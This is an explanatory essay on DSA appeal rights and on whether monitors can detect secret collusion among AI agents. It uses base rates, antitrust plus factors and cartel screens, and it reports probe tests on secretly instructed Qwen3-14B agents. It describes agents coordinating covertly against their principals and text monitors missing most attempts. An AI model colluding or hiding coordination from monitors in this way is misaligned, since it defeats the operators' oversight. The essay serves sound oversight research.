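Under Article 17, a hosting service must give a user clear and specific reasons when it restricts their content for being illegal or breaking the service's terms. This covers removing or demoting a post, stopping payments, and suspending an account. The service must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, why the content broke that rule, and how the user can challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of automated means to find the content or make the decision. A writer should therefore learn that a detector was involved, but Article 17 does not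 expressly require the service to disclose the detector's error rate or threshold.

Article 20 requires online platforms to offer a free internal complaint system for at least six months after the decision. The platform must reverse the decision if the complaint gives it sufficient reason to. It may not decide complaints by automated means alone, such as by running the same essay through a second detector. A writer could submit drafts with the complaint or explain that a model had only corrected the grammar.

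If that fails, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body charges the user little or nothing and should normally decide within 90 days. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the decision, and the user can still go to court.

These rights have gaps. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21, though not from Article 17. A service that has no contact details for an anonymous writer does not have to send reasons. A label that says "AI-generated" but leaves the post equally visible may not count as a restriction.

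The Act defines content moderation as something the service provider does, so it probably does not cover most deletions by Wikipedia's volunteer editors, even though the EU has designated Wikipedia a very large platform. It does not require newspapers or book publishers to accept a writer's work, because they choose what to publish rather than host users' material. It probably does not help a researcher whose paper ICML rejected either, so the researcher would have to rely on the conference's own rules. The Act also does not require a reader who posts an accusation to hear the author's side first, although the author may be able to report the post to the platform or sue for defamation.

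## Can monitoring of outputs show that AI models are secretly colluding?

Companies increasingly give work to AI agents, which are language models that use tools and send messages to carry out a task. Several agents may share one job, with one writing a piece of software and two others reviewing it. Some of them could use ordinary-looking messages to coordinate against the interests of the people they serve. For example, the two reviewers might approve a change they both had grounds to reject, while their logged messages look like normal discussion.

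Developers and operators therefore monitor what agents write. They face the same problem as a university checking essays, except that collusive messages are probably far rarer than AI-written essays.

### Rare events and false alarms

Computer security researchers faced this problem more than 20 years ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagined a small computer network that records 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. A detector that catches both and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000 will raise about three alarms a day, two of them correct. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms will be correct.

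As with essays, sensitivity matters much less than the false positive rate. At the lower false positive rate, 66% of alarms are correct if the detector catches every break-in, and 58% are still correct if it catches only 70% of them. Axelsson also worried about how false alarms affect the person who has to respond, because research on power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false.

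Suppose a company's agents exchange ten million messages a day, ten of them collusive. A monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 10,000 messages. With a sensitivity of 90%, it would catch nine of the collusive ones, so about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 900, which would be very strong evidence in most essay cases, but here the prior odds that a message is collusive are one in a million. If each flag took five minutes to check, the company would need about 100 people working full time.

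For half the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to be just under one in a million. To support that figure, the developer would need to test more than three million honest messages without a single false alarm.

Judging whole conversations instead of single messages makes the task easier. If the ten million messages form 100,000 conversations, and all ten collusive messages are in one of them, a false positive rate of 0.1% per conversation gives about 100 false alarms a day. A small team could read those, though at most one alarm in 100 would be right.

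### Why copies of one model look coordinated

Similar writing style is little evidence that two agents are colluding. Companies often run many copies of one model, and those copies write alike whether or not they have ever exchanged a message. Similar style is about as likely among honest copies as among colluding ones, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Similar choices by copies of a model are weak evidence of collusion, because copies can make the same choice without communicating. Suppose one copy working alone would approve a particular faulty change 95% of the time. Two copies working independently would then both approve it about 90% of the time. Even if colluding copies always approved it, the likelihood ratio in favor of collusion would be only about 1.1.

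Agents may also act alike because they are responding to the same facts. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of hotels in a business district, where demand is higher during the week. Every hotel knows what day it is, so their prices rise and fall together without any agreement. Agents with the same instructions and documents will often reach the same conclusion too.

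A badly designed test can also show coordination where there is none. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) examines an incident in which thousands of agents, identifying themselves as OpenAI models, used a small German wiki to help each other with their tasks. Murtuza tested whether different agents tended to edit the same page at about the same time. The test counted pairs of edits by different agents, then shuffled the agents' names many times to see what count chance would produce. The result looked highly significant, with a p-value of about 0.0005.

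However, the program had already discarded every pair of edits by the same agent. The count was therefore 2,286,667 out of 2,286,667, and no shuffle could produce a higher one, so the test would have found coordination in any data. Once Murtuza corrected the mistake, the edits showed the opposite pattern, with the same agent tending to make several edits close together. Yet the agents' own posts showed that they had coordinated, which the timing of the edits failed to reveal.

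### What competition courts look for

Competition law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Two petrol stations that charge the same price may have made a secret agreement, or each may be watching the other's sign. US courts do not accept parallel pricing alone as proof of a cartel. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct and "a bare assertion of conspiracy" are not even enough for a lawsuit to proceed, according to Mondaq's *Court Rejects Traditional "No Set of Facts" Formulation of Conley v. Gibson*.

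Courts look for further evidence, known as plus factors. Page explains in *Communication and Concerted Action* that a plus factor must tend to exclude the possibility that the firms were merely reacting to each other. One example is conduct that would be against a firm's interest unless the others had agreed to do the same. Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues (2011) complain in *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* that lists of plus factors usually ignore how strong each one is, and propose a way to rank them. The strongest are actions with a high likelihood ratio, meaning that firms would very probably take them under an agreement and very rarely without one.

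Pricing software has raised these questions again. Guests of several Atlantic City casino hotels allege that the hotels fixed room prices through a program they all used. According to *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何映辰, 2026), the guests say the hotels gave the program private data on prices and occupancy and followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. A lower court dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court revived it on 29 July 2026. The only other appeals court to consider the issue had upheld a dismissal (Covington, *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit*, 2026).

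The ruling lets the case continue but does not find that the hotels colluded. The court accepted that a hotel can have its own business reasons for using such software, according to MLex's *Atlantic City hotel operators must face US antitrust case, appeals court rules* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that claims of an agreement can go forward if competitors pooled confidential information in the program, but not if they merely used the same program.

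AI agents that are copies of the same model are like companies that use the same pricing software. A plus factor for AI agents might be that one agent passed another confidential information that the second agent's task did not require. Another might be that an agent accepted a worse result on its own task when this made sense only if a second agent then did its part.

Investigators can also rerun the events with communication between the AI models switched off, which a court can't do in a case about hotels. Suppose two AI reviewers both approve a faulty change in 91% of runs when they can exchange messages and 90% when they can't. Communication then explains almost none of the joint approvals. If the figures are 60% and 3%, communication clearly made a difference, but this doesn't prove collusion, because one reviewer may have passed an honest mistake to the other.

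### How well statistical screens find cartels

Competition authorities also search for cartels with screens, which are statistics that tend to differ when firms collude. Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, tested screens on 584 Swiss tenders, mostly for road building and maintenance. Four known cartels had rigged 299 of the tenders, or 51%. The firms chose a winner in advance, and the others deliberately bid higher. The rigged bids tended to be close together, except for an unusually large gap between the two lowest.

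Huber and Imhof trained two programs on such measures and tested them on tenders they had held back from training. One was a regression that concentrates on the most useful measures, and the other combined three machine-learning methods.

| Program | Threshold | Competitive tenders wrongly flagged | Rigged tenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.5 | 18% | 14% |
| Combined methods | 0.5 | 15% | 17% |
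| Either program | 0.7 | about 10% | about 30% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the combined program was about 5.5 times as likely to flag a rigged tender as one that wasn't rigged. Since half of these tenders were rigged, about 85% of its flags were right. In a market where cartels rig 5% of tenders, only about 23% of its flags would be right.

The conditions were also unusually favourable, because every bidder on a rigged tender belonged to the cartel and the researchers knew which tenders were rigged. Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, cite earlier work in which accuracy was only 61% to 77% when some bidders were outside the cartel. Their own program, which links tenders that share most of their bidders, averaged 84% accuracy across 12 markets when they tested it on markets it had not been trained on. It did poorly on another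 market, for milk in the United States, where collusion hardly changed the pattern of bids.

A screen can seem much more accurate if researchers train and test it on the same cartel. *Public procurement cartels* (2026) reports 97% accuracy then, but 70% to 84% across different cartels and countries. When Huber and Imhof trained their combined program on three cartels and tested it on the fourth, it found 97% of the rigged tenders but wrongly flagged 25% of the competitive ones. A monitor trained on one known case of collusion among AI agents may also be less accurate on the next.

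### What a pricing audit can certify

Prices can also rise without any agreement. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes studies in which independent learning programs, given only their own past profits, learned to charge more than competitive prices. Most of the studies had two firms running the same algorithm, so the effect may be weaker in larger and more varied markets.

Hartline, Long and Zhang therefore proposed an audit that examines a seller's results instead of looking for communication. It measures calibrated regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned by replacing each price it used with the best alternative. If a price is p, the cost of each item is c, and the seller would sell x(p) items at that price, then

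profit = (p − c) × x(p)

Suppose a seller charges €10 and sells four items a day, but would have sold eight at €8. If each item costs €4, the daily profit is €24 and could have been €32, so the regret is €8 a day. A competitive seller would have cut the price. If the seller keeps charging €10 for months, it should fail the audit.

Suppose the auditor knows only that the cost is between €4 and €7. At a cost of €7, the seller earns €12 a day and would have earned only €8 at the lower price, so it has no reason to cut its price. The seller passes because the audit certifies only "plausible non-collusion", meaning that the prices would be competitive for some believable cost. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

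*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) addresses both kinds of error. The original audit required a pricing program to have some chance of trying every possible price, which many honest sellers would not want. The new version drops this requirement and assumes the worst about prices the seller never tried, so fewer competitive programs should fail. But in simulations, some programs that had settled on high prices still passed when the auditor allowed for costs far above the real ones. The audit also covers only one run of a program, so a pass does not certify how the program will behave in another market.

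Auditing other AI agents this way requires a measure of how well they could have done. For the software reviewers, it might be the number of known faults they approved. The operator could not tell from a high number whether the reviewers had colluded or were just bad at finding faults, but could replace them in either case.

### Tests on language-model agents

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) report the most informative test of collusion monitors so far. They had groups of three to eight copies of the language model Qwen3-14B discuss a decision and then vote. In 1,000 discussions, some members had secret instructions to push for the option the evidence did not support. Another 1,900 discussions counted as innocent, including some where members refused the same instructions or coordinated in private for an honest reason.

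The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of the innocent discussions, then measured how many collusion attempts the monitor caught before the vote.

| Monitor | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Language models reading the public messages | 10% and 25% |
| Classifiers trained on the agents' messages | 18% and 20% |
| Best probe | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' own decisions to join or refuse | 45% |

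A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally while it writes, so it does not monitor outputs. The text-only monitors missed at least three-quarters of the attempts to collude. Reading the text more carefully would probably not have helped much, because in 57% of attempts no colluder publicly argued for the chosen option before the vote.

The best probe's 86% also overstates how well it detected collusion. Mohsin and Rahman found that it mostly identified agents that had received the instructions, whether or not they followed them. When they removed the instructions from the text the model was processing, the probe ranked a colluder above a refuser only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also rebuilt another team's published detector, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, so a flag was almost no evidence that an agent had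 decided to collude.

The false positive rate also changed with the task. A threshold that gave a rate of 1% on one kind of decision gave 2.5% or 4% on another. Another test used agents that had learned to collude through training instead of instructions. The best probe flagged every colluding group in that test, but also 21% to 28% of the innocent ones.

Even a reliably measured false positive rate of 1% would be too high for the company with 100,000 conversations a day, which would get 1,000 false alarms a day. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best probe still caught 70% of attempts. But the researchers had only 3,894 innocent discussions for measuring false positives, so the 0.1% figure is based on about four of them.

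### Too few confirmed cases

To measure a monitor's sensitivity, a developer needs cases known to be collusion, and very few such cases exist outside of experiments. Suppose a monitor catches all five cases that an operator has confirmed. A monitor with a sensitivity of only 55% would catch all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out that the monitor misses nearly half of all cases.

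Confirmed cases are also likely to be the ones that are easy to detect, because somebody has already caught them. The cartel records have the same bias. Reading a random sample of unflagged messages would avoid it, but if ten messages in ten million are collusive, a reviewer would have to read about a million to find one.

Researchers therefore tell agents to collude, which may not resemble what agents do unprompted. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) tried probes on agents that had judged each other's work without being told to collude. The dataset labels at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds. Three probes did no better than chance, and another did slightly better. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 searched the agents' justifications and reflections for explicit reasoning about collusion and found it in only two of the 229 rounds.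 The researchers could not tell whether the other agents had colluded deliberately or just judged badly.

Mohsin and Rahman also tested discussions from the same source. Their probe did no better than chance, but a simple classifier based on word counts ranked collusive cases above innocent ones 89% of the time, because the agents had discussed the collusion openly in their messages. Monitoring outputs can work well when agents don't hide their collusion, but this is little evidence of how well it would detect secret collusion.

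### From alarm to restriction

A missed case of collusion can do harm repeatedly if many copies of a model behave the same way. A false alarm can interrupt useful work and may lead a developer to retrain or withdraw a sound model. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every alarm is too costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes a policy of waiting before responding.

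Huber and Imhof recommend that an authority looking for cartels first flag suspicious tenders, then check whether particular firms or regions keep appearing among them. Imhof and colleagues add that authorities need targeted suspicion of identifiable firms before they can justify a dawn raid. Operators of AI agents could take a similar approach.

An alarm should at first only save the records and start another automatic check. Suppose a second monitor repeats 80% of the correct alarms and 0.5% of the false ones. It would reduce the earlier 10,009 alarms to about 57, of which seven would be correct. The operator should measure those percentages, because two monitors that check the same text may misclassify the same jargon.

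Investigators could then read the 57 conversations in full, look for plus factors, and rerun the tasks with the agents unable to communicate. If suspicion remains, the operator could stop those agents from exchanging messages, or have a person approve their joint decisions, before considering pausing every copy of the model.

The rule for weighing harms before making an accusation also applies here. If leaving colluding agents running does 20 times as much harm as wrongly pausing honest ones, a pause is justified when the probability of collusion exceeds about 5%. That probability was about 0.1% after the original alarms, too low to justify a pause, but it is about 13% after the second check, which is enough for a short pause while somebody investigates. Retraining or withdrawing the model would do more harm if the agents were honest, so it needs stronger evidence.

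The operator, the business that runs the agents, should see the flagged messages and the monitor's version, threshold and measured error rates. The operator may have an innocent explanation, such as having told the agents to share information. If the developer is a different company, it needs enough detail to reproduce the behaviour and should see the evidence that its model was involved, since identifying a model from its style is unreliable. Users need less technical detail, but if a restriction delays or reverses a decision about them, they should know why and be able to ask a person to review it.

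### Pausing a system and punishing a person

Pausing an AI system can be justified with less proof than punishing a person, because a pause is easy to reverse and need not imply that anyone did wrong. A student who is expelled may lose a career, and a later apology will not restore it. Engineers can similarly take a lift out of service because it makes a strange noise, without first proving that the cable is damaged.

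*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law should not tolerate parallel pricing by AI agents as it does parallel pricing by people. It proposes requiring certification before agents make market decisions, so that a regulator would not have to prove an agreement first. It also presents the opposing view that the experiments are too artificial to predict behavior in real markets and that reacting to competitors is ordinary, lawful conduct.

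The law tolerates tacit collusion between people partly because courts lack a workable remedy. As Hartline, Long and Zhang recount, Judge Breyer asked in 1988 how anyone could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. That reason is weaker for software, because an operator can control what information a program receives.

The argument for a lower standard has limits because a pause can also harm people. If the agents schedule hospital operations, stopping them could do more harm than the suspected collusion, and the operator should require more proof. Pausing a widely used model because of two agents at one business could disrupt thousands of others. A temporary pause may become permanent if nobody has to justify it, so it should expire unless investigators find further evidence.

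The lower standard also applies only to the pause. If a company uses the same alarm to sue the developer or dismiss the employee who set up the agents, the accused firm or person should have the usual chance to see the evidence and respond. The best probe in Mohsin and Rahman's test mostly detected that an agent had received instructions to collude, which does not show who wrote them.
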